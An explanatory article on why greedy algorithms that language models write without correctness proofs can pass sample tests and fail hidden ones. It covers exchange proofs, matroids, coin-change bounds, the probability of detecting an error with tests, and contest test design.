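# Greedy algorithms written by language models without correctness proofs: why they pass sample tests and fail edge cases

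## What a greedy algorithm is and how one is proved correct

A greedy algorithm builds an answer step by step, taking whichever choice looks best at each step and never revising it. A cashier uses one when making change by always handing over the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount still owed. For some problems, a greedy algorithm provably gives the best possible answer on every input, but for others it gives a worse answer on a few inputs, and the program looks much the same in both cases.

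Large language models, the AI systems that write text and program code on request, often propose greedy algorithms without a proof of correctness. The resulting programs can pass the few examples printed with a problem and still fail on less typical inputs. The theory that separates sound greedy algorithms from unsound ones is decades older than the models. (It has no connection with "greedy decoding", which is a way of choosing a model's next word.)

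### Optimization problems and greedy rules

An optimization problem has many feasible solutions, meaning answers that obey the constraints, and a score that ranks them. The University of Washington course reading *From DP to greedy* gives the example of cutting up a log. Any list of lengths that adds up to the length of the log is feasible, and the task is to find the list whose pieces sell for the most. Comparing all feasible solutions would find the best one, but their number usually grows very quickly with the size of the input. A greedy algorithm avoids this problem by building a single solution without comparing it with any others.

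The greedy rule is the criterion by which the algorithm makes each choice, and one problem usually has several possible rules. In the minimum spanning tree problem, for example, the goal is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. Kruskal's algorithm repeatedly takes the cheapest remaining road that does not close a loop, and this rule is optimal. Taking the most expensive such road each time is also a greedy rule. It makes no sense for minimizing cost, but the same course reading points out that it gives the right answer whenever the original map has no loops, because then only one solution exists.

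No agreed definition covers every algorithm that people call greedy. Chekuri's lecture slides, *Greedy Algorithms* (2023), instead list typical features: small steps without backtracking, decisions that ignore the global situation, and often a fixed and simple order of priority. Chekuri considers the ease of inventing such algorithms both an advantage and a danger, since it is "easy to lull oneself into believing they work". According to the University of Washington's *Minimum Spanning Trees and Greedy Algorithms* (2024), one can often invent two or three greedy algorithms for a problem, but it is rare for even one of them to be correct.

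### Two properties, and the contrast with dynamic programming

The standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, by Cormen, Leiserson and colleagues, says that "no way works all the time" for telling whether a greedy algorithm will solve a given problem, but two properties help most. A problem has the greedy-choice property for a particular greedy rule if some optimal solution contains the choice that the rule makes. That choice is then safe, because it can still lead to an optimal solution. A problem has optimal substructure if an optimal solution contains optimal solutions to smaller problems of the same kind. If a problem has both properties, the algorithm can be proved correct by induction: the first choice is safe, what remains is a smaller problem of the same kind, and the same reasoning applies to it.

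Optimal substructure alone does not guarantee that a greedy algorithm is correct. The textbook illustrates this with a thief whose knapsack holds 50 pounds. The shop has three items: 10 pounds worth $60, 20 pounds worth $100, and 30 pounds worth $120. Per pound they are worth $6, $5 and $4. If the thief can take any fraction of an item, taking the most valuable per pound first is optimal. The thief takes all of the first two items and 20 pounds of the third, for $240. If each item must be taken whole or left behind, a thief following the same rule takes the first two items, has no room for the third, and ends with $160 and 20 pounds of empty space. Taking the second and third items would have brought $220.

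Both versions have optimal substructure. If one item is removed from the best load, the rest must be the best load for the remaining capacity, or the whole load could be improved. But the ingot version lacks the greedy-choice property because no optimal load contains the item worth most per pound.

Dynamic programming is the usual method for such cases. It solves smaller versions of the problem, stores their answers, and makes a choice only after comparing what each option would lead to. For the ingots, let V(i, w) be the greatest value obtainable from the first i items within a weight limit of w. If item i weighs wᵢ and is worth vᵢ, and fits within the limit, then

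V(i, w) = max( V(i − 1, w), vᵢ + V(i − 1, w − wᵢ) ).

The left-hand term is the best value without item i, and the right-hand term is the best value with it. For the third item and the full 50 pounds, these are 160 and 120 + 100 = 220, so the thief packs the item. Dynamic programming needs a table with an entry for every item and every weight limit, while the greedy method keeps a single running total. Feige (2017), in *Greedy algorithms and Matroids*, calls greedy "the ultimate form of dynamic programming": it maintains one partial solution where dynamic programming maintains many, and a problem needs much more structure before one is enough.

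### A proof in full: earliest finish first

Suppose a university has one lecture hall and a list of requests for it, each with a start time and a finish time. The interval scheduling problem is to grant as many requests as possible without overlap, where one request may begin at the moment another ends. The greedy rule "earliest finish first" grants the request that finishes soonest, removes every request that overlaps it, and repeats with the rest.

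To see why the rule is optimal, let g be the interval that finishes earliest, and let O be any optimal set of intervals. If O contains g, the first choice is safe. Otherwise, let k be the interval in O that finishes first. Every other interval in O starts when k finishes or later, and g finishes no later than k, so replacing k with g creates no overlap. The new set is as large as O, so it is also optimal, and it contains g, which establishes the greedy-choice property.

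The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of intervals. The claim is obvious for a single interval. With more than one, once g is chosen, the intervals that do not overlap it form a smaller interval scheduling problem. Removing g from an optimal set that contains it leaves an optimal set for the smaller problem, because a larger set there, together with g, would beat the optimum for the whole problem. By the induction hypothesis, the greedy rule finds equally many intervals in the smaller problem, so adding g back gives as many as the optimum has.

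This is an exchange argument, a proof that one can turn any optimal solution, step by step and without making it worse, into the solution the greedy rule builds. Hadzilacos (2023), in *Greedy algorithms for scheduling problems*, uses the term only for proofs that repeatedly swap two out-of-order jobs in a complete schedule, and calls a proof like the one above a "promising set" argument, while noting that the two are similar.

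Hadzilacos also proves the interval result with a "greedy stays ahead" argument, which compares the greedy intervals with those of an optimal set, both listed from left to right. By induction, the t-th greedy interval finishes no later than the t-th optimal one. If the optimal set had an extra interval, it would start after the last greedy interval finished, and the algorithm would have added it, so there is no extra interval. Both proofs depend on the fact that finishing early leaves the most room for later intervals.

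An exchange argument can also produce the greedy rule. Feige works through an example in which jobs run one after another on a single machine. Job i has length lᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the goal is to minimize the sum, over all jobs, of weight times finishing time. Suppose job i runs immediately before job j. Swapping them leaves every other job's finishing time unchanged and replaces a term wⱼlᵢ in the sum with wᵢlⱼ. The swap therefore lowers the sum exactly when wᵢ/lᵢ is smaller than wⱼ/lⱼ, so the rule is to run the jobs in decreasing order of weight divided by length. Any schedule that breaks this order has two neighbouring jobs that can be swapped to lower the sum.

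"Shortest job first" is optimal when all the weights are equal, as Chekuri proves with the same kind of swap, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose job A has length 1 and weight 1, and job B has length 3 and weight 6. Running A first gives a total weighted completion time of 1 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 25, while running B first gives 6 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 22.

### Plausible rules that fail

The wording of the lecture-hall problem doesn't suggest choosing requests by finishing time. Two other rules sound just as sensible, but each can be refuted with only three intervals. "Earliest start first" puts the hall to use as soon as possible, and "shortest first" picks the requests that take up the least time.

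The course notes *Greedy Algorithms* (2021) give the intervals 1–9, 2–3 and 3–4 as a counterexample to "earliest start first", meaning a valid input on which the rule gives a wrong answer. The rule takes 1–9, which overlaps both of the others, so it selects one interval when two were possible. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because a request that starts first and lasts all day can block any number of short ones. Feige observes that if no interval completely contains another, sorting by start time and sorting by finish time give the same order. On every such input, "earliest start first" makes the same choices as the correct rule, "earliest finish first", so any counterexample must have one interval nested inside another.

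"Shortest first" fails on the intervals 0–5, 4–7 and 6–11. The rule takes 4–7 first because it has length 3 and the other two have length 5. Since 4–7 overlaps both of the others, the rule ends with one interval, while the optimal set, {0–5, 6–11}, has two. An exchange argument for the rule fails on the same example. It would have to replace one interval in the optimal set with 4–7, but 4–7 would still overlap the other, so both would have to be removed, leaving one interval instead of two.

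"Shortest first" always finds at least half the optimal number of intervals, a claim Chekuri sets as an exercise. Each interval the rule takes is the shortest one left. If it overlapped three intervals of an optimal set, the middle one would lie strictly inside it and be shorter, so the rule would have taken that one instead. Each choice therefore rules out at most two optimal intervals. A program built on this rule is incorrect, but it often finds the optimal number on input where intervals seldom straddle the gap between two longer ones.

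A subtler rule takes the interval that overlaps the fewest others. It handles both of the small inputs above correctly, but Chekuri refutes it too, with more intervals. One counterexample has four intervals in a row, 0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–19, along with 8–11, three copies of 3–6 and three copies of 13–16. The interval 8–11 overlaps only two others, fewer than any other interval does, so the rule takes it, which rules out 5–9 and 10–14. The rule can then take only one interval on the left and one on the right, for a total of three, although the four intervals in the row could all have been chosen.

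One added sentence in a problem statement can make a provably optimal greedy algorithm wrong. Suppose each request brings in a fee and the university wants the most money instead of the most requests. Give 4–7 a fee of 10 and the outer two intervals a fee of 1 each. "Earliest finish first" now collects 2 when 10 is possible, because exchanging k for g preserves the number of intervals but not necessarily their total fee. "Highest fee first" also fails. With fees of 3, 4 and 3, it takes the middle interval for 4 when the outer two would bring in 6. Chekuri solves this weighted problem with dynamic programming.

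### The Rado–Edmonds theorem

Mathematicians know exactly when a greedy rule works for one large family of problems. Each problem has a finite set E of elements and a collection F of subsets of E, which are called independent. F must contain the empty set, and removing elements from an independent set must always leave an independent set. For example, F could contain all sets of non-overlapping intervals, or all sets of items that fit in a knapsack. Every element has a non-negative weight, and the goal is to find an independent set with the greatest total weight. The weight-greedy rule goes through the elements from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one if the set of kept elements stays independent.

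The pair (E, F) is a matroid if it has one further property: whenever X and Y are independent and X has more elements than Y, some element of X that is not in Y can be added to Y while keeping it independent. *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971) uses an equivalent definition, in which all the independent sets within any subset of E that cannot be extended within that subset have the same size. Early choices therefore cannot leave the algorithm stuck with a smaller set than other choices would have produced.

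The Rado–Edmonds theorem then reads:

> The weight-greedy rule finds an independent set of greatest weight for every non-negative weighting if and only if (E, F) is a matroid.

*The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* credits Richard Rado (1957) with proving that the greedy rule works on every matroid, and David Gale (1968) and Jack Edmonds (1971) with proving the converse. *A Formal Analysis of Algorithms for Matroids and Greedoids* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and Rimpapa, 2025) gives a machine-checked version of the theorem.

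Feige gives short proofs of both halves. Suppose (E, F) is a matroid. Let e₁, e₂, … be the elements the rule takes, in order, and let f₁, f₂, … be the elements, from heaviest to lightest, of any other set in F to which nothing more can be added. Both sets have the same size. Suppose fⱼ were heavier than eⱼ for some j. The set {f₁, …, fⱼ} has one more element than {e₁, …, eⱼ₋₁}, so by the matroid property one of its elements can be added to the smaller set. That element is at least as heavy as fⱼ, and therefore heavier than eⱼ, so the rule would have taken it instead of eⱼ. Hence no fⱼ is heavier than the corresponding eⱼ, and the total weight of the f's cannot be greater than that of the e's.

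For the converse, suppose (E, F) is not a matroid. Then there are independent sets X and Y, with X the larger, such that no element of X outside Y can be added to Y without making it dependent. Suppose each element of Y has weight 1 + 1/|X|, where |X| is the size of X, each other element of X has weight 1, and everything else has weight 0. The rule takes all of Y and then cannot add any element of positive weight. Its total is |Y| + |Y|/|X|, which is less than |Y| + 1 and therefore less than |X|, while X itself weighs at least |X|. This proof also shows how to construct counterexamples. For the three intervals from before, with Y = {4–7} and X = {0–5, 6–11}, the middle interval gets weight 1.5 and the others get weight 1. The rule's total is 1.5, and the optimum is 2.

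Forests are the standard example of a matroid. Let E be the roads on a map, and call a set of roads independent if it contains no loop. A loop-free set of k roads joins n towns into n − k connected pieces. If X and Y are loop-free sets and X has more roads, X leaves fewer pieces, so some road in X must run between two different pieces of Y, and adding that road to Y closes no loop. This property is why Kruskal's algorithm is correct, but most familiar problems don't have it. Of nine standard problems that Korte (2002), in *Matroids*, describes in terms of independent sets, only the two about spanning trees and forests give matroids in general. The other seven include the knapsack, the travelling salesman and the matching problem, which pairs up the points of a network.

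The greedy algorithm can fail on the assignment problem, which asks for the most profitable way to give each worker one job. Edmonds remarked that anyone who had taught this problem had probably seen students propose the greedy algorithm for it. Suppose worker A earns 10 on job 1 and 9 on job 2, while worker B earns 9 on job 1 and 1 on job 2. The greedy algorithm gives job 1 to A and leaves job 2 for B, for a total of 11, while the other assignment earns 18.

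Korte also gives the exact limit on how far the weight-greedy rule can fall short of the optimum. Within any subset of E, the independent sets that admit no further element of the subset can differ in size. The rank quotient, q, is the lowest ratio of the smallest such set's size to the largest's, taken over all subsets. The rule always achieves at least q times the optimum, and for some weights it achieves exactly that. The rank quotient is 1 for matroids and at least one half for matching problems, so a greedy matching always achieves at least half the optimum. No such constant bound exists for the problem of choosing points in a network so that no two are directly linked. In a star-shaped network whose centre weighs slightly more than any one tip, the rule takes the centre and can then take none of the tips.

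The theorem says only that, outside matroids, *some* weighting defeats the weight-greedy rule. Many other weightings may not. If the outer two of the three intervals weigh 5 each and the middle one weighs 1, the rule is right. A particular input can also be a matroid when the general problem is not. Any two of the thief's three ingots fit in the knapsack but all three do not, so "most valuable first" is optimal for those three weights at any prices. If the stock is instead one 50-pound item worth $130 and two 25-pound items worth $100 each, the rule takes $70 less than the best choice would.

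The theorem also doesn't rule out other greedy rules, such as those that use finishing times, because it covers only the heaviest-first rule. The lecture-hall problem is not a matroid, and when every interval has the same weight, the heaviest-first rule leaves the order of choice open. Choosing the interval that finishes earliest still solves it. *Greedy Algorithms*, a chapter from an early edition of the Cormen textbook, notes that matroid theory does not cover this problem. Matroid theory also does not cover Huffman codes, which compress text by giving common characters short codewords. Huffman's greedy algorithm builds the code as a tree by repeatedly merging the two rarest items. Another exchange argument proves it optimal by showing that moving the two rarest characters to the deepest places in the tree never makes the compressed text longer.

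A programmer with a new problem and a plausible greedy rule usually has to prove the rule correct by hand. Chekuri's course requires a proof for every greedy algorithm, partly because attempting one helps show which of several rules is likely to work.

### How a programming problem is posed and judged

Most tests of whether language models can solve algorithmic problems borrow their format from programming contests. Each problem statement describes the task and the exact form of the input and output. It also gives input limits, for instance at most 200,000 intervals with times up to a billion, and a time limit of perhaps two seconds. A solver can infer a lot about the method from these limits. No program can try every subset of 200,000 intervals, but sorting them takes a fraction of a second, so the solver has reason to look for something as fast as a greedy rule.

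The statement usually ends with sample tests, also called public tests, which are a few small inputs with their correct outputs. The solver then submits a program, with no argument for its correctness, to an automatic judge. The judge runs the program on hidden tests, which the solver has not seen, and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means that the program gave a correct output on every test, and "wrong answer" means that it gave an incorrect output on at least one. Other verdicts cover programs that crash or run out of time or memory. A counterexample leads to a "wrong answer" only if it is among the tests. For example, if no hidden test for the lecture-hall problem makes "shortest first" fail, the judge accepts a program that uses this rule.

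## Why a wrong greedy rule can pass small tests

The chance that tests catch a wrong greedy rule depends on how many valid inputs expose the error and how the tests were chosen. Making change with coins of 1, 10 and 25 is a convenient example because simple arithmetic gives every amount for which the greedy rule fails.

### Coins of 1, 10 and 25

Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 10 and 25. The rule "largest coin first" is optimal for every amount up to 29, but for 30 it uses six coins, one 25 and five 1s, when three 10s would be enough.

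An optimal payment contains at most nine 1s, because a 10 could replace ten of them, and at most four 10s, because two 25s could replace five of them. Its 1s and 10s therefore total at most 49. If the amount is 25q + r, where r is from 0 to 24, the greedy rule uses q coins of 25. An optimal payment must use either q or q − 1 of them, since with fewer, the 1s and 10s would have to cover at least 50.

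Let a be the tens digit of r and b its last digit. With q coins of 25, the payment needs a tens and b ones, so it has q + a + b coins. With q − 1 coins of 25, the small coins must cover r + 25:

- If b is 4 or less, that takes a + 2 tens and b + 5 ones, for a total of q + a + b + 6. The greedy payment is better by six coins.
- If b is 5 or more, it takes a + 3 tens and b − 5 ones, for a total of q + a + b − 3. The greedy payment is worse by three coins.

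So from 25 upward, the rule fails exactly when the remainder after division by 25 is 5–9 or 15–19, and each time it uses three more coins than necessary. The amounts from 25 to 999 form 39 blocks of 25 with ten failures each, for a total of 390. The rule is right on every amount below 25 and on 1000, so it is right on 610 of the amounts from 1 to 1000.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a share p of the possible test inputs exposes an error. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent tests all miss it with probability

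(1 − p)ᵏ.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, give the same formula as the probability that at least one of k tests detects a failure, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. It assumes the tests are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use.

For a 95% chance of detection, (1 − p)ᵏ must fall to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, a tester then needs about 3/p tests. If amounts are chosen at random from 1 to 1000, the coin error has p = 0.39. The table compares an error about that common with a much rarer one.

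| Share of inputs that expose the error | Chance that 3 tests miss it | Chance that 40 tests miss it | Tests for 95% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 22% | about 1 in 750 million | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 99.97% | 99.6% | about 30,000 |

Three public tests and 40 hidden ones are realistic numbers for a contest problem. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used 28 of the harder problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems for evaluating language models. These problems had an average of 2.86 public tests and 37.5 hidden ones. Forty random tests would almost certainly catch the coin error, but they would have about a 0.4% chance of catching the rarer error.

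A well-chosen test can reject far more wrong programs than a random one. Yoshiyama and colleagues had a small language model attempt each of their problems 512 times. For each problem, they then looked for a set of tests that rejected as close as possible to three quarters of the wrong attempts. The sets averaged only 1.54 tests. But the researchers chose these tests after seeing which wrong programs each one rejected. Someone who writes tests before any program exists has to guess what the wrong programs will look like.

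### Why samples are not random draws

The share p depends on both the program and the source of the tests. For the same coin program, p is 0.39 for random amounts up to 1000, 0.3 for amounts up to 100, and 0.2 for amounts up to 50. It is zero for amounts up to 29, so no number of tests in that range would expose the error.

Sample tests tend to be short and use small numbers because their author wants readers to be able to check by hand that they have understood the problem statement. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests meant to find failures, which should be unusual, from tests meant to build confidence, which should resemble everyday use. An input written to explain a problem statement doesn't serve either purpose especially well. The solver, whether a person or a model, has also seen the samples before writing the program and may have chosen a greedy rule because it fits them. In that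 case, passing the samples is weak evidence that the rule is correct.

Adding tests helps much less when they all repeat the same misunderstanding, because they are far from independent. If a batch of five independent tests misses an error half the time, six such batches, or 30 tests, would all miss it only once in 64 times. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote the tests used to choose one program from 64 candidates, on coding tasks with a false premise. Going from five tests to 30 left the rate of wrong choices unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by less than three percentage points on another.

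A common remedy is to divide the inputs into classes, such as short, long, sorted and repetitive, and test something from each class. Hamlet and Taylor simulated this under many assumptions about where failures occur. In their variations on an earlier model, the same number of random tests was always at least 80% as effective as testing by class. Classes gave a clear advantage only when they singled out inputs that were likely to fail. For the coin program, the useful classes are the remainders after division by 25, but a tester who knew that would already have found the error.

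### An error that needs nine intervals

A counterexample to the coin rule is a single amount, so a random amount has a fair chance of exposing the error. Other rules fail only when many parts of the input are related in a particular way, such as "fewest conflicts first", the lecture hall rule that picks the interval overlapping the fewest others.

The counterexample given earlier has eleven intervals, including three copies of 3–6 and three of 13–16. The middle interval, 8–11, conflicts with two others, the first and last intervals conflict with three each, and the rest conflict with four each.

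The copies are essential. With one copy on each side, the end intervals have only one conflict, so the rule starts there and gets the right answer. With two copies on each side, the input has nine intervals and the end intervals tie with the middle one, so a program fails only if it breaks the tie in favour of the middle. *Interval Scheduling via examples*, a set of course notes, asks readers to find a counterexample with fewer than eleven intervals, and the nine-interval input is one under that tie-break.

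A test with only eight intervals can't make the fewest-conflicts rule fail, at least if the program recounts the conflicts after each choice. Suppose the rule's first mistake is to take an interval m. Among the intervals still available, let e be the one that finishes first and f the one that starts last. By an exchange argument, some optimal set contains both e and f. m must overlap at least two members of that set, because otherwise it could replace the one it overlaps without making the set smaller, and taking it would not be a mistake.

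Neither of the two members of the optimal set that m overlaps can be e. Every interval that overlaps e is still running just before e finishes, so if m overlapped e, it would also overlap all the others that do. It would also overlap e itself and another member of the optimal set. That would give m more conflicts than e, and the rule would not have chosen it. The same reasoning excludes f, so m overlaps two other members of the optimal set, b and c.

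Since the rule picks m, e and f must each have at least two conflicts as well, and none of these can be with m, b or c. That makes at least nine intervals: m, b, c, e, f, and two more for each of e and f. An interval that overlaps both e and f cannot reduce this total, because it also overlaps m and so raises the number of conflicts that e and f need. If there is no tie, e and f need three conflicts each, so the minimum is eleven.

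So this wrong rule passes every possible test with eight intervals or fewer. Even stress testing, which compares a program's output with that of a slow but reliable program on many generated inputs, would not reveal the error if the inputs were that small.

Hidden tests can miss a structured error too, even when a short input would expose it. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a problem where the goal is to get the highest total score by repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a list and scoring the difference between them. Two programs had passed all of a benchmark's tests, but on the seven-number list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one answered 159 and the other 167. Removing 98 with 77, then 86 with 25, then 2 with 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. No sequence of legal removals gives 167. The second program had solved an easier problem, in which paired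 numbers did not always have to be neighbours when removed.

### Filtering many candidates

People who use language models often generate several programs and keep one that passes the samples. This removes many wrong programs, but the survivors are less reliable than their perfect record on the samples suggests. Suppose a share c of the candidates is correct, and a wrong candidate passes the samples with probability s. If every correct candidate passes, the share of wrong programs among the survivors is

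(1 − c)s / (c + (1 − c)s).

Suppose 30 of 100 candidate programs are correct, and 20% of the wrong ones pass the sample tests. All 30 correct programs pass, along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 14 of the 44 programs that pass are wrong, or about 32%. On a harder problem, where only 5 of the 100 candidates are correct and 20% of the wrong ones still pass, 19 of the 24 programs that pass are wrong, or 79%.

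Generating more candidates doesn't change these shares. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this caps the accuracy of drawing programs from a model until one passes. In the example with c = 0.3, the accepted program is right 68% of the time whether it was the second attempt or the two-hundredth. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will do better than the weaker one, however many attempts the weaker one gets.

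On hard problems, extra attempts can do harm. Suppose each attempt has a c = 0.05 chance of being correct, and a wrong program has an s = 0.2 chance of passing the sample tests. A single attempt then gives a correct program 5% of the time, a wrong program that passes 19% of the time, and nothing that passes 76% of the time. With unlimited attempts, a program eventually passes, but it is wrong 79% of the time. If accepting a correct program scores +1, accepting a wrong one scores −1, and accepting none scores 0, the average score falls from −0.14 with one attempt to −0.58 with unlimited attempts, so making no attempt is better than either. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on short programming tasks, where the best number of attempts was often below ten even with no penalty for making more. For a weak model and a high penalty for errors, the best number could be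 zero.

They also found that weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and that a larger share of their programs that passed were wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the link between a model's accuracy and its false positive rate on three sets of programming problems, including one drawn from contests. In the 2024 experiments, the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

The formula uses one value of s for all wrong programs, but some errors are much more likely than others to pass the samples. Suppose that 56 of the 70 wrong programs crash or misread the task, and that the other 14 use a greedy rule that is right on every small input. The samples reject all 56 and none of the 14, so s is still 0.2 on average, but every wrong program that remains uses a plausible greedy rule. A second set of small samples would remove none of these 14, whereas it would leave only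 about three if its results were independent of the first set's.

A model that relies on samples can therefore miss most of the wrong programs that pass them. In one experiment in *MExAS* (2026), the model GPT-6.1-Sol had to pick out the rejected programs from 6,109 contest submissions without seeing the hidden tests. It ran the programs on the samples in their problem statements, and 4,091 passed. It mostly reviewed only the ones that failed, and it missed 197 of the 221 rejected submissions that pass every sample. These submissions included both greedy and non-greedy programs, and some failed as soon as an ordinary input value changed.

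### Wrong rules and boundary slips

Programmers use "edge case" for two kinds of failure that need different tests. A wrong rule leads to bad choices even when the program implements it correctly. A boundary error is a coding mistake that makes a sound rule fail on special inputs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) similarly distinguishes "idea errors" from implementation errors.

"Earliest finish first" is optimal for the lecture hall, but a program that uses it can still have bugs. It may crash when there are no requests, or refuse a request that begins at the moment another ends. If it stores only one request per finishing time, it may discard the wrong one when two tie. For example, given 1–3, 0–5 and 4–5, it might keep 0–5, discard 4–5, and grant one request when two were possible. In the version with fees, 200,000 requests worth up to a billion each could bring in 200 trillion. An ordinary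 32-bit integer holds at most about 2.1 billion, so the total would overflow and be wrong.

A tester can look for slips with a checklist taken from the problem statement: the smallest and largest inputs, equal values, and numbers just on either side of a limit. The coin program passes such a checklist. It pays 1, 2, 9, 10, 11, 24, 25, 26, 999 and 1000 correctly, but it is wrong on 39% of the amounts from 1 to 1000, including 30, which is not next to any limit in the statement. Ten random amounts from that range would have had a 99.3% chance of exposing the error.

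The repairs also differ. Changing one comparison can fix a coding slip without changing the rule, but adding a special case to pay 30 with three 10s would still leave the program wrong on 31 and 388 other amounts up to 1000. A failure on a tie can be harder to classify. "Earliest finish first" is proven correct however the program breaks ties, so a wrong answer there points to an error in the code. The nine-interval input also involves a tie, but "fewest conflicts first" fails on the eleven-interval version however the program breaks ties.

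### When a finite check is a proof

For coins, a handful of tests can prove the greedy rule correct. List the coins in increasing order as c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, with c₁ = 1 and at least three coins. Kozen and Zaks (1994), in *Optimal bounds for the change-making problem*, proved that if "largest coin first" fails on any amount, the smallest amount x on which it fails satisfies

c₃ + 1 < x < cₙ₋₁ + cₙ.

For coins of 1, 10 and 25, if the greedy rule fails, the smallest amount x at which it fails must lie strictly between 26 and 35, so only the eight amounts from 27 to 34 need checking. The rule fails at 30. If it had been right on all eight, it would have been right on every amount.

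The lower limit holds because amounts below c₃ can use only the two smallest coins, and the greedy rule is always optimal for those. The greedy rule is also optimal for c₃, which takes one coin, and c₃ + 1, which takes two.

For the upper limit, let G(x) be the number of coins the greedy rule uses and M(x) the smallest number possible. Adding any coin c to a payment of x − c gives a payment of x, so M(x) is at most M(x − c) + 1, and the two are equal if some optimal payment of x contains c. Suppose x is at least cₙ₋₁ + cₙ and the rule is optimal on every smaller amount. Pick any coin c from an optimal payment of x. If c is the largest coin, the rule's first choice is safe, and it pays the rest optimally too. Otherwise c is at most cₙ₋₁, so x − c is still at least cₙ, and the rule would begin paying x − c with the largest coin. Hence

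G(x) = 1 + M(x − cₙ) ≤ 2 + M(x − cₙ − c) = 2 + G(x − cₙ − c) = 1 + G(x − c) = 1 + M(x − c) = M(x).

The rule is therefore also optimal on x, so the smallest failure can't be that large. Neither limit can be tightened in general. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the smallest failure is 6, just below the upper limit of 3 + 4. With coins of 1, 10 and 18, it is 20, the smallest amount the lower limit allows.

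Chang and Gill had also confined the search to a finite range in 1970, but a much longer one. For coins of 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16, their result required checking 385 amounts, while the newer limits leave 20. Kozen and Zaks also proved that at the smallest amount where the greedy rule fails, paying some coin first and then applying the rule to the rest always uses fewer coins. A tester therefore needs only the greedy program, not the optimal answers. With coins of 1, 10 and 25, for example, the greedy rule uses six coins for 30, but paying one 10 and then applying the rule to the remaining 20 uses three.

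For three coins with values 1, c and d, the check takes one division. Let q and r be the quotient and remainder when d is divided by c. The greedy rule fails on some amount exactly when 0 < r < c − q. For 10 and 25, q is 2 and r is 5, which is less than 8, so the rule fails. Replacing 25 with 28 makes r equal 8, and the rule is then optimal for every amount. With 27 it fails again, because it uses four coins to make 30 when three 10s are enough.

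When a contest problem gives the coin values as input, the greedy rule must work for every set of coins the statement allows, but it fails for most sets. If the two larger of three coins are random whole numbers below a large N, the probability that the rule is optimal for every amount is about 8/(3√N), or roughly 8% for N = 1000. A sample with familiar coins such as 1, 5, 10 and 25 uses one of the minority of sets for which the rule works.

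The number of amounts to check under Kozen and Zaks's limits grows with the coins' values. *Combinatorics of the change-making problem* (2008) describes a later method that avoids this. For k coins, it produces a list of candidates that grows only as k² and includes the smallest counterexample, if one exists. Judging a single large amount can be harder. Kozen and Zaks showed that deciding whether the greedy payment of a given amount is optimal is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

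Few problems have a limit like the one for coins. The proof of that limit relies on the fact that removing a coin from a large amount leaves a smaller amount for which the greedy rule picks nearly the same coins. In most problems, removing part of the input can change every later choice, so a rule that works on small inputs may fail on large ones. Even when a limit is known, there may be too many inputs within it to test. With whole-number times from 0 to 19, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ different sets of eleven lecture-hall requests if requests can repeat. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 12,000 years.

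Hamlet and Taylor describe the difficulty in general terms. If a tester could divide the inputs into classes so that a program was either right on every input in a class or wrong on every one, one test per class would be enough. But showing that the classes have this property takes the same kind of reasoning as proving the program correct.

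## Contest judges and early code benchmarks, to 2024

Programming contests dealt with unproved greedy programs long before language models wrote any. According to nor, who has tested many contests on the website Codeforces, organizers could hardly require proofs unless contestants wrote their solutions in a proof language such as Lean. Contests instead check programs by running them on hidden tests.

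### How setters build hidden tests

The people who write contest problems are called setters. A writer who goes by "nor" wants setters to begin with an algorithm and a proof that it is correct, and warns that "it can be easily seen that this greedy works" is not a proof. Setters also write a validator, which checks that every test obeys the input limits, and a checker, which determines whether an output is acceptable.

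For the tests, nor recommends every possible input up to some small size, random inputs of the largest size, and inputs that break each wrong method the setters can think of, including "faulty greedy solutions". Before the contest, testers also submit shortcuts. If one passes, the tester should find an input that breaks it or prove it correct. In nor's experience, this mostly happens with greedy programs.

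Testing every set of up to eight intervals would not expose the rule "fewest conflicts first", which is correct on all of them. Setters would have to think of the rule themselves or hope that a random large input broke it. Guessing the worst case is also risky. A commenter on nor's post parodied the usual reasoning by arguing that reversing sorts any list, because a decreasing list is the hardest to sort and reversing sorts it.

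### Tasks that suit a judge badly

Forišek (2006) argued in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation* that for some tasks, no choice of tests is good enough. He went through the tasks of the 2003, 2004 and 2005 International Olympiads in Informatics, a contest for school students, looking for wrong algorithms that were easy to find and write but still scored far too well. Each task was worth 100 points, divided among the tests, so a program earned points for every test it passed.

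His greedy example is *Farmer*, from 2004. The input is a network of separate loops and lines, and the task is to choose Q points with as many links as possible between them. A complete loop has as many links as points, while a line has one fewer. If the loops contain at most Q points in total, the greedy rule of taking every loop and then the longest lines is correct. If they contain more than Q, the answer is Q when some of the loops add up to exactly Q points, and Q − 1 otherwise. With loops of 3, 5 and 7 points, the answer is 10 for Q = 10 but 8 for Q = 9.

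The correct solution uses dynamic programming to tell these cases apart, but Forišek's program flipped a coin. Its expected score was at least 50 points on any set of tests and about 90 on the real ones, most of which did not require a guess.

This argument depends on partial credit. Codeforces rejects a solution for a single wrong answer, and a program that guessed by coin flip would pass twenty tests that need a guess only about once in a million attempts. When an answer is easy to guess, setters can also ask for the construction behind it, as nor suggests. For *Farmer*, that would mean listing the chosen points.

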